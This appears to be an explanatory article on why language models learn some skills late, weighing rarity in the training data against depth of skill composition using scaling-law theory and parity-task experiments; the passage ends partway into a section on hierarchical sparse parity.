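# Why language models learn some skills late: rarity in the training data or depth of composition

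## What it means for a skill to be learned late

A large language model is a neural network that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. By learning to do this from very large collections of text, the model also learns skills such as spelling, translating, recalling facts and adding numbers. Some skills appear early in training and in small models, while others appear only with far more data, more training or a much larger network. Researchers have two main explanations for the late ones. Either the skills are rarely needed to predict the training text, or they combine many simpler skills that the model must learn first.

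### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a text. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have made that token more probable. One such adjustment, computed over a batch of many texts, is a training step. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

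Cross-entropy loss measures the model's error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss developers quote is the average over many tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and 0 if it gave 1.

Models learn arithmetic and geography because predicting text well requires them, although neither is specified in this procedure. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: continuing a conversation between physicists requires knowledge of physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires the ability to add, since memorising every sum of large numbers would be very wasteful. A skill, in this sense, is a piece of knowledge or a procedure that lowers a model's prediction error on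 the passages that require it. Recalling the capital of France and doing long division are both skills.

A model's scale can be measured by its number of parameters, the number of tokens in its training data, or its compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. All three vary so widely that researchers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about four in total.

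As scale grows, the average loss falls in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back. In a power law one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, which gives a straight line on doubly logarithmic axes. The general form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states it, is

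L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the model size, the data or the compute, L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor and found α of about 0.076 for parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Exponents this small mean that very large increases in scale buy modest reductions in loss. The slope can also differ from one range of scale to another, so a scaling law is a fit to the range that researchers have measured.

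Such a law predicts a model's average loss but not which skills the model has. The average can fall smoothly even when the loss on individual skills drops suddenly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, show this with 64 artificial tasks. In each task, a network must tell whether two particular bits of a random string add up to an odd or an even number. Some tasks came up often in training and others rarely. The network learned each task abruptly, and at different times, yet the weighted average loss declined gradually, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task. The pattern is less clear in real text. In the Pythia models, a public family of language models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several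 sizes.

### Fixing the moment of learning

A skill is learned late if a model needs more data, training steps or parameters to pass a test of it than to pass tests of most other skills. Researchers usually test the model at every checkpoint and record the first one at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 91 small tasks, such as naming a country's capital or doing a two-step sum, with thresholds of 50% and 80%. To compare models of increasing size, researchers can instead record the smallest model that passes.

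The choice of threshold affects how similar the order of learning looks across models. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, the point at which a model reaches half of its own best accuracy on the task. The rank correlation between models' learning orders (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) then fell from 0.86 to 0.53. They attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score very early without being able to do the task in any useful sense.

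When a skill counts as learned also depends on the score used. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the probability that models assigned to the right answer reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed its threshold. But accuracy at that midpoint was typically between 0 and 15%, so the models were improving at tasks they still mostly failed. This is a good reason to date skills by accuracy, though progress starts well before that date.

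When a model learns a skill also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Pythia models at each of five sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some of the ten never learned it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten did, but at widely varying training steps, though larger models learned it earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the same skill can appear to improve either smoothly or suddenly with scale, depending on the random starting parameters. The point at which a skill appears in a single training run is therefore weak evidence of when models usually learn it, and the order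 of two skills that appear close together may be due to chance.

The best-known late skills are called emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion parameters for the same jump. The critical size therefore differs between models, and the paper notes that better data or a better design could lower it.

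Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness may come from all-or-nothing scoring, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. If a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right half of the time, independently, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it is right 59% of the time, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump in accuracy on whole answers. Wei and colleagues had found a year earlier that on six tasks the loss improved at small model sizes where accuracy did not change. But they argued in the same paper that scoring could not fully explain the jumps, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

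If one skill needs ten times as much data as another to pass the threshold, it is late whether its curve rises steeply or gently before that point. All-or-nothing scoring does bias the order of learning, though, because it makes any skill with a long answer or many steps appear to be learned later.

### Rarity and depth

The use frequency of a skill is the share of the training data on which the skill helps prediction. According to the rarity explanation, a model learns a skill late because its use frequency is low. For example, naming the capital of an obscure district takes one step of recall, but perhaps only a handful of training documents contain both names. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. They found that models answered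 more accurately when this count was higher, and estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the questions with the fewest such documents. The most precise theoretical version of the rarity explanation is the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a network learns indivisible skills in order of use frequency.

According to the depth explanation, a model learns a skill late because it combines many simpler skills. An example is a chain of five arithmetic operations: add 5 to 7, multiply by 3, subtract 6, divide by 2, add 4. Each operation is very common, but every one after the first uses the result of the one before. A model that answers without a chain of thought (intermediate steps written out before the answer) has to carry all of those results internally. The compositional depth of a skill is the number of simpler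 skills that must be applied in sequence, each to the result of the previous one, so the depth here is five. Skills with no simpler parts are called atomic, and skills built from them are called composite.

Wei and colleagues offered both ideas as intuitions. They suggested that a task with a given number of sequential steps might require a network with at least a proportional number of layers, and that a task that relies on world knowledge might require enough parameters to store that knowledge. Theories of scaling laws have divided along similar lines. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) distinguishes theories that break a task into separate units whose frequencies follow a power law from theories that start from the hierarchical structure of the data.

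With artificial data, an experimenter can vary one cause and hold the other nearly constant. Minniti and colleagues used 64 equally complex bit-string tasks, and the more frequent ones were learned earlier (rank correlation −0.80 between frequency and time of learning). In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) instead varied depth of composition and kept frequency nearly equal. They trained networks on equal numbers of examples of four atomic tasks and the composite of all four, and the networks learned the atomic tasks first. A small difference in frequency remains, because every composite example also uses the four atomic tasks, so each atomic task comes up twice as often as the composite.

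### Why the two are hard to separate

A skill composed of other skills can never be needed more often than any of its parts, and it is usually needed far less often. Suppose one passage in 1,000 needs skill A, one in 1,000 needs skill B, and the two needs are independent. Then one passage in a million needs both. In a training set of a trillion tokens, cut into a billion passages of 1,000 tokens, about a million passages need A and a million need B, but only about 1,000 need both. If a third skill is equally common and independent, only about one passage in the whole set is likely to need all three.

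Assuming independence overstates how rarely related skills are needed together. A passage that needs multiplication is much more likely than an average one to need addition. If half of the passages that need A also need B, then one passage in 2,000 needs both, which is not much rarer than either alone. Pairs of skills from unrelated fields will be closer to one in a million.

Meanwhile, the number of possible skill combinations grows rapidly with their size. A k-tuple of skills is a set of k atomic skills that one passage or task needs together, not necessarily in sequence. With 1,000 atomic skills, there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 8 trillion 5-tuples. The number of k-tuples grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of skills, as *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) points out, so even a large training set will probably omit many of them. Minniti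 and colleagues describe the same pattern in natural language. At the bottom are a few routines that almost every text uses, such as identifying a noun phrase. Far above them are a great many specialised skills, such as finding an off-by-one error in a program's loop, each of which is needed only occasionally.

A composite skill can therefore appear late for either reason. If a model does single operations well but fails at chains of five, its training text may have contained few such chains, or chaining may be hard however many examples there are. We can't tell which from when the model first succeeds. The obscure capital isn't a pure case of rarity either, since the model must understand the question and know what a capital is before it can use the rare fact.

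Forecasters need to know whether rarity or depth delays a skill, because the two imply different gains in skill from a given multiplication of data, parameters or compute. If rarity is the obstacle, a forecaster can estimate from the skill's frequency of use how much more text a model needs to learn it. If depth is the obstacle, the forecaster has to know how much more data, parameters or compute each further step requires, and whether a change in training can reduce that amount.

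## The rarity view: skills are learned in order of how often they are needed

The rarity explanation assumes that a model needs a certain number of examples of a skill before it learns that skill. Two theories formalize this idea, and both explain why average loss falls so slowly. At any scale, many rare skills remain unlearned, and each affects only a small fraction of the text.

### A learner that only remembers

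Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model whose error falls as a power of the amount of data. Take an endless list of items, such as words, each with a label that never changes. Item i makes up a share θ_i of the data. The learner stores every item it meets together with its label. In a test it answers correctly if it has met the item before, and otherwise fails. After n examples its expected error is

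E(n) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

summed over all items. Each term multiplies the chance that item i comes up in the test by the chance that it never came up in the n examples.

After n examples, the learner has met most items with a frequency above 1/n and few of those below it. Its error is therefore roughly the combined frequency of all items rarer than 1/n, and how fast this total shrinks depends on how the frequencies tail off. In many kinds of data, an item's frequency is a power of its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. The most common word in a typical text, for example, occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Hutter showed that if the item at rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−β), with β = α/(1+α). This gives β = 0.5 for α = 1 and β = 0.091 for α = 0.1, and fits to simulated data came close to both values.

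Standard statistical models don't usually give exponents this small. When a learner estimates a fixed number of parameters, its error typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), and Hutter also found n^(−1) for items whose frequencies fall exponentially. Learning curves are slow only when the rare items together make up a large share of the data.

Hutter also tried the model on real text, the first 20,469 words of a file from the Calgary Corpus, a collection for testing data compression. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but with more data the error fell faster than a power law would, because a finite text contains a finite number of words. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" but believed it captured a true reason for scaling laws in data. The model leaves out generalisation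 and has no counterpart to network size.

### The quantization model

A network that has learned to add can add numbers it has never seen, so a theory of language models needs a larger unit than the memorised item. Michaud and colleagues use the quantum, an indivisible skill or fact that a network has either learned or not. Their model rests on three hypotheses:

- Prediction breaks down into a countable set of quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
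- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so there is a best order in which to learn them, and well-trained networks follow it. More data or a larger network only takes the model further along the same sequence.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

To derive the scaling law, number the quanta from the most to the least used. Quantum k helps on a share

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

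of all tokens. Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that every token calls on exactly one quantum, and that the loss on the token is b until the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

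The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks, and the approximation replaces that sum with an integral. The constant a is the floor of the scaling law, and the excess loss above it is proportional to n^(−α). If α is 0.083, a network that learns ten times as many quanta still has 83% of its excess loss. Michaud and colleagues also worked through a case in which rarer quanta reduce the loss more, instead of every quantum reducing it by the same amount, and the curve stayed close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

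The remaining step is to work out how many quanta a network can learn with given resources. If each quantum takes up c parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/c of them. The excess loss then falls as N^(−α), so the exponent for parameters, α_N, is simply α. For data, suppose that the network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the network learns is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), this gives

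n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and excess loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

This is Hutter's exponent, and Hutter's learner corresponds to τ = 1. Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for training steps if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. The exponent for data, α_D, should therefore equal α_N/(1+α_N), which is always smaller than α_N. It is smaller because a network with ten times the parameters has room for ten times the quanta, but ten times the data yields fewer than ten times as many, since each further quantum is rarer than the last.

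If a network needs 100 examples to learn a skill, and one token in 10 million calls on that skill, the network must train on a billion tokens to learn it. A skill 100 times rarer, needed on one token in a billion, takes 100 billion tokens. With α = 0.083, the rarer skill is also about 70 times further along the sequence, so on the model's assumptions a network with room for it must be about 70 times as large. If a developer made the rarer skill 100 times more common in the training text, the network would learn it after a billion tokens. In this theory, how late a skill is learned depends on the mixture of training text, not on the skill's difficulty.

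The theory also explains why models improve steadily on some tasks and suddenly succeed on others. Performance will rise steadily on a benchmark that draws on many quanta scattered along the sequence, and jump on one that depends on a single quantum or on several close together.

The power law in use frequencies is an assumption, but a plausible one, because knowledge tends to branch. Medicine divides into specialties, specialties into diseases, and diseases into treatments and complications. Suppose that each topic splits into ten narrower ones. If the ten together came up as often as the topic above them, frequency would be inversely proportional to rank. If they came up 83% as often, because some passages never go into detail, frequency would fall as rank to the power −1.083. Small values of α can therefore arise simply because topics keep dividing and lose a little use at each division,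 though real topics don't divide so evenly.

### Five hundred subtasks that differ only in frequency

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Each input has 100 random bits and a label that identifies one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three bits among the 100, and the network must determine whether their sum is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which three bits matter. All the subtasks are equally hard, but their frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common comes up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on 10,000 to 5 million examples.

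As in the smaller experiment of Minniti and colleagues, the loss on each subtask dropped suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly, here along a power law. The network failed at a subtask when the amount of data or the network size was below a rough threshold, and succeeded above it. Networks with more data or more neurons learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent.

The exponents did not match the theory exactly. The number of training steps needed to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81, whereas the theory predicts −1. A subtask 100 times rarer therefore took about 40 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times. The exponent for the fall in loss with training steps was 0.45, well above the predicted 0.29. The exponent for parameters was below its predicted value when α was small and above it when α was large. The number of subtasks learned from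 a given amount of data did approximately follow the theory once Michaud and colleagues included those that networks learned after test loss reached its minimum.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, connected the theory to the way networks train. In their simplified model, each skill is a separate mathematical function. They solved the model's training equations exactly and obtained the same exponents for data, steps and parameters. Every skill follows the same S-shaped curve over time, and rarer skills follow it proportionally more slowly. They then tested the equations on a two-layer network, which has to discover the skills for itself. After training the network on one skill to set a single constant, they closely predicted when a network trained on five skills of different frequencies would learn each one. The network needed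 about 800 examples of each skill, whatever the skill's frequency, and about four hidden neurons to carry it out. In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the time at which each skill began to appear also grew with its frequency rank as the theory predicts.

In some individual runs with few neurons, the network used them for a rarer skill and missed a more common one. Nam and colleagues suspect that the random starting parameters happened to favour the rarer skill. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues compared also showed effects of chance. The hypothesis that networks learn quanta in order of use is therefore strictly false for individual runs and can hold only for averages over many runs. It predicts the order best when skills differ greatly in frequency. A skill that is 100 times rarer than another will nearly always come later, but one that is 20% rarer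 may not.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

Nobody knows the quanta of natural text in advance, so testing the theory on a language model requires a way to find them. Michaud and colleagues first measured how the mean loss of the Pythia models changes with model size on about 10 million tokens of test text. Over the six smallest models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the seventh and largest model, which did not fit the trend. If α is 0.083, the use frequencies of quanta should fall as rank to the power −1.083.

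The researchers looked for candidate quanta by comparing gradients. The gradient for a token is the direction in which training on that token would change the model's parameters. If the model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicted correctly and confidently, and used an algorithm to group them into clusters with similar gradients. Many clusters were coherent. One consisted of different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence, such as the next item in a numbered list. In most clusters, however, the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason.

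Michaud and colleagues then ranked the clusters by size. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, size fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. They put the uncertainty of this measurement at 0.2 or more and considered the agreement encouraging. They also tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where it gave a slope of about −1.1 and the true slope was −1.4.

This is weak support, because an uncertainty of 0.2 around −1.24 allows any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Ten times the parameters would remove 9% of the excess loss at the lower end and 64% at the upper end. A test that cannot distinguish these cases provides little evidence on whether the frequencies of the quanta match the measured scaling exponent. A simpler explanation for a slope near −1 is that word frequencies have such a slope, as Hutter's text file showed. Most of the clusters predicted a single token, so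 their sizes may partly reflect how common the words are. The sample also contained only tokens that the smallest model already predicted well, so it left out the late-learned skills that the theory is supposed to explain.

### Gradual improvement

A further problem for the theory is that the loss on most tokens in real text improves at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum, and polygenic if many quanta each contribute a little. Gradual improvement would then mean that most tokens are polygenic, with quanta that are learned at different scales. For example, predicting the next word of a physics dialogue could plausibly benefit from grammar, vocabulary, the speakers' habits and several facts about physics.

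This reading fits any curve, because a sudden drop supports the hypothesis and so does a gradual decline, provided that enough quanta are involved. Even the sudden drops are uncertain evidence, because the experiment used one model at each size, and a drop on a single token could be an accident of that model's training. Michaud and colleagues wrote that discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption and that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process. In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud conceded that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis and suggested a weak version of it.

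This concession weakens the rarity explanation less than it may seem to, because the derivation of the scaling law doesn't need discrete steps. Suppose the loss on tokens that use skill k declines gradually along some curve g as the network sees more examples of the skill. The excess loss is then the sum of p_k · g(D·p_k) over all skills. If every skill follows the same curve, the total still falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), whatever the curve's shape, as long as the loss on each skill eventually falls faster than the average does. The exact solution of Nam and colleagues has this form, with an S-shaped g. The result depends on a skill ten times rarer making the same progress with ten times the data.

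So a gradual curve on a single token is evidence against indivisible quanta, but not against the claim that models learn skills in order of how often they are used. This second claim is also easier to test, because it requires measuring how often a skill is needed in text and when models reach a given accuracy at it, and neither measurement depends on finding the skill's indivisible parts.

### Do the exponents agree?

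One prediction of the quantization model needs no list of quanta at all. Since α_D should equal α_N/(1+α_N), researchers can check it against any experiment that varies both parameters and data. The best-known one is DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which asked how best to divide a compute budget between the two. It described the loss with a sum of separate terms,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

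where E is the floor, and reported exponents of 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The quantization model predicts 0.253 for data. Michaud and colleagues noted in 2023 that the measured value was slightly closer to their prediction than to the rival idea that the two exponents are equal, but called the evidence across studies too messy to decide the matter.

A year later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to data from the original study and got exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. From the new parameter exponent, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, about five standard errors too low. The model requires the data exponent to be clearly smaller than the parameter exponent, but the two are equal within the margin of error. For the Pythia models, the prediction of 0.077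 is too high, since their loss fell with training steps at exponents between 0.037 and 0.06.

The formula itself may be part of the problem. A sum of separate terms implies that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. In the quantization model this can't be right. A network that has no room for further quanta gains nothing from more examples. Michaud's 2026 essay derives a joint law in which the number of quanta depends on both resources at once:

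n(N, D) = 1 / (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))

with an excess loss of n^(−α). If data is plentiful, parameters set the limit, and if the network is very large, data does.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this law on 20 combinations of network size and data, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and from 100 to 400 million different tokens, which the networks read repeatedly. The penalty for having less data grew with network size, as the joint law requires and the Chinchilla formula rules out. The quanta law had a typical error of 0.0125 in loss, compared with 0.0265 for the Chinchilla formula, even though it has four adjustable constants and the Chinchilla formula has five. When they added a fifth constant to the quanta law, to control how sharply the limit passes from parameters to data, the error fell to 0.0080. They found the same ranking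 of the three laws when they predicted the runs with the most data from the rest, and when they used another group's measurements.

This is the best quantitative support that the quantization model has from language models, but the fits hold the relation between the exponents fixed. A law with the wrong relation might do as well, as long as it let parameters and data interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted a law that permits this check. It reads

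L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

where all three exponents are free. The law of Xu and colleagues is the special case in which b = a/(1+ak). With unlimited data the excess loss falls as N^(−ak), and with an unlimited network as D^(−bk), so multiplying the exponents gives values to set against the prediction. Videau and colleagues used two collections of training runs: Farseer, a published set of 404 runs, and their own SK-Grid of 134. On Farseer the products are 0.13 for parameters and 0.16 for data, and the data exponent is again too large. On SK-Grid they are 0.23 and 0.20, close to what the quantization model predicts.

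| Data | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pythia (training steps), Michaud and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037–0.06 |
| Farseer, fit by Videau and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SK-Grid, fit by Videau and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

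The parameter exponent ranges from 0.083 to 0.35 across these rows, so any single value should be treated with caution. Part of the spread comes from the floor, because a fit with a higher floor attributes more of the curve's flattening to it and gives a larger exponent. On the Farseer runs, the Chinchilla formula puts the floor at 0.45 and the formula of Videau and colleagues puts it at 0.03, and no run is large enough to show which is right. The 0.083 for Pythia describes the whole mean loss, whereas the theory concerns only the excess above the floor. If the true α were nearer 0.35, the predicted slope for the clusters would be −1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measured −1.24.

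Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such fits can disagree. On four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues used, they searched for all fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's result. When extrapolated beyond the data, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Standard errors of 0.02 therefore understate the uncertainty in any one pair of exponents. The mismatch in the refitted Chinchilla data is still evidence against the simple form of the quantization model, in which every quantum takes up the same number of parameters and needs the same number of examples. It doesn't refute the idea that common skills come first, because a different relation between a quantum's rarity and the parameters and examples it needs would change the exponents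 but not the order.

### Power laws without skills

Even a perfect match between the exponents would leave room for other explanations, since several theories produce power laws without any skills. Michaud and colleagues discuss some of these, including a solvable model by Maloney, Roberts and Sully in which the network's internal features are random and only the final layer learns to combine them. If the correlations in the data are spread over many directions whose strength falls off as a power law, the network's loss also falls as a power law, and its loss curve can look the same as a language model's. Sharma and Kaplan instead derived the exponent from the number of dimensions along which the data effectively varies.

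This objection is correct about the loss curve. The smooth decline of the average loss doesn't show that skills are learned in order of frequency, because it also fits theories with no skills in them. But the objection doesn't affect the evidence on individual skills. In multitask sparse parity, and in the similar experiment of Minniti and colleagues, the subtasks differed only in frequency, which largely determined the order of learning. Kandpal and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in language models on factual questions. The theory's assumptions are also most credible for facts, because a network either knows the capital of an obscure district or doesn't, and knowing it rarely depends on knowing another district's capital.

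The assumptions are less credible for skills such as long division. The sparse parity subtasks are independent by construction, and Nam and colleagues could solve their model exactly only because no skill in it affects the learning of another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that real quanta may form a hierarchy of dependencies, in which a network can't learn some of them, however often they are needed to predict the text, until it has learned others.

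## The depth view: a composite skill must wait for its parts

The depth explanation is based on these dependencies between skills. A composite skill could be learned late because it works only when all its parts work, so it has to wait for the part learned last. Or it could be late because a network can't learn it at all until simpler skills provide the intermediate results it needs. Researchers have clean experiments for both ideas, nearly all on artificial tasks.

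### Success as a product

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each training image showed one object with a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small), so there were eight possible kinds of object. The researchers trained on 5,000 images of four kinds, each paired with a code for its properties, and then tested whether the models could generate the other four. Three of those differed from the nearest training kind in one property, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differed in two.

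Three classifiers, one each for shape, colour and size, judged each generated image, and the score was the product of the probabilities they gave to the requested properties. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training images, but up to the tenth pass it drew almost everything in red, the majority colour. Around the twentieth pass, it learned to use blue for the kinds of image one step from the training set. It suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle around the fortieth pass. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned the kinds closer to the training set first.

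The composite skill appears suddenly because its score is the product of the scores for its parts. If a model gets shape and size right with probability 0.9 but colour with probability 0.1, the average of the three is 0.63, which looks like good progress, but the product is only 0.08. As colour improves to 0.9, the average rises to 0.9 and the product to 0.73. Okawa and colleagues also scored the images additively, and the curve rose smoothly, which they considered deceptive.

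They put the idea into a formula. Suppose that a network has a probability p of learning each part in any one time step, that it learns the parts independently, and that it never forgets them. The probability that it has learned all n parts after t steps is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With more parts, the curve stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply. The delay grows slowly, with the logarithm of n, because each doubling of the number of parts adds about the same number of steps. With p = 0.01, a network has an even chance of having learned a single part after 69 steps, all of 4 parts after 183, and all of 16 parts after 315.

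This logarithm makes long delays hard to explain by depth alone. If a composite skill had to wait only for the last of several equally easy parts, a skill with 16 parts would take less than five times as long to appear as a skill with one. Some language-model skills appear orders of magnitude later than others, and the formula can't account for such gaps unless one of the parts is very late.

In the image experiment, the model learned the small blue triangle late because it learned colour late, and it learned colour late because blue was underrepresented in the training set. Okawa and colleagues varied rarity by adding between 0 and 300 images of a single kind. The model learned to change the colour with about 10 images, but needed more to learn to change the shape. It also needed more examples for kinds of object that were missing from the training set than for those that were in it.

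The parts also have to appear separately in training. In one run, one property value appeared in the training images only on triangles. The model learned the value and the shape as one thing, and drew triangles when the code specified circles. Further training on the missing kinds of image either failed to fix the error or overwrote what the model had already learned.

Results on photographs of celebrities, classified by gender, smile and hair colour, partly confirmed this. The model generally learned combinations nearer to the training set first, but it learned one unseen combination before it had mastered the combinations in the training set. The researchers attributed this exception to the gender imbalance in the photographs. They also warned that their observations don't transfer directly to large models.

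### Parities built from parities

In the experiment with 500 parity subtasks, each example used a single subtask, so the network never had to combine them. Michaud and colleagues, in their work on narrow AI, introduced compositional multitask sparse parity, in which an example can use several subtasks at once and the answer is the parity of all their bits together. If each subtask has three bits, a composite of two is the parity of six bits. A network that can already compute the answers to both subtasks can easily get the composite answer, because the sum of the six bits is odd exactly when one answer is odd and the other is even.

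The main experiment used 64 bits, four atomic subtasks of four bits each, and one composite of all four, which is a parity of 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. When the training data contained the four atomic subtasks and the composite in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion samples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion samples, although they saw at least as many examples of it as the first group.

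This is the strongest evidence for the depth explanation. Every training example in the second group required the composite skill, so if frequency alone set the order, networks would have learned it first. They learned it only when simpler tasks made up four fifths of the examples.

Parity produces such a clear result because partial knowledge of it doesn't help. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 relevant bits can predict the answer no better than by tossing a coin. Training improves a network through small adjustments that each have to reduce the error a little, and here almost nothing short of the full answer reduces it. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the atomic examples let the first hidden layer compute the four small parities, so the second layer only has to find a parity of four values.

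Results from shallower networks fit this explanation only in part. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took much longer. The researchers checked whether the number of parameters explained the difference and found that it probably did not. But the shallow networks also did better with atomic examples than without them, although they have no second layer in which to combine the results of the first. Some of the benefit of the simpler tasks must therefore come from something other than combining results across layers. And 13 of the 40 deeper networks failed to learn the composite even though their data contained every part.

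Michaud and colleagues called their task "fairly contrived" and noted that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Few real skills are likely to be like a 16-bit parity, which gives no reward until the last piece is in place. Someone who understands half a proof or knows half the words in a sentence can predict the next word better than someone who understands none.

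### A hierarchy with shortcuts

Minniti and colleagues designed a task in which a partial answer does help. In their hierarchical sparse parity, the subtasks form trees, and each subtask has two bits of its own. The answer to the subtask at the root of a tree is the parity of its two bits. Every other subtask's answer is the NAND of its parent's answer and the parity of its own bits. NAND is a logical operation that gives "false" if both inputs are true and "true" otherwise. The researchers chose it because the order of combination matters, so a long chain can't be reduced to one large parity. The network receives the bits, a label for the subtask and the correct answer, but no information about the tree.

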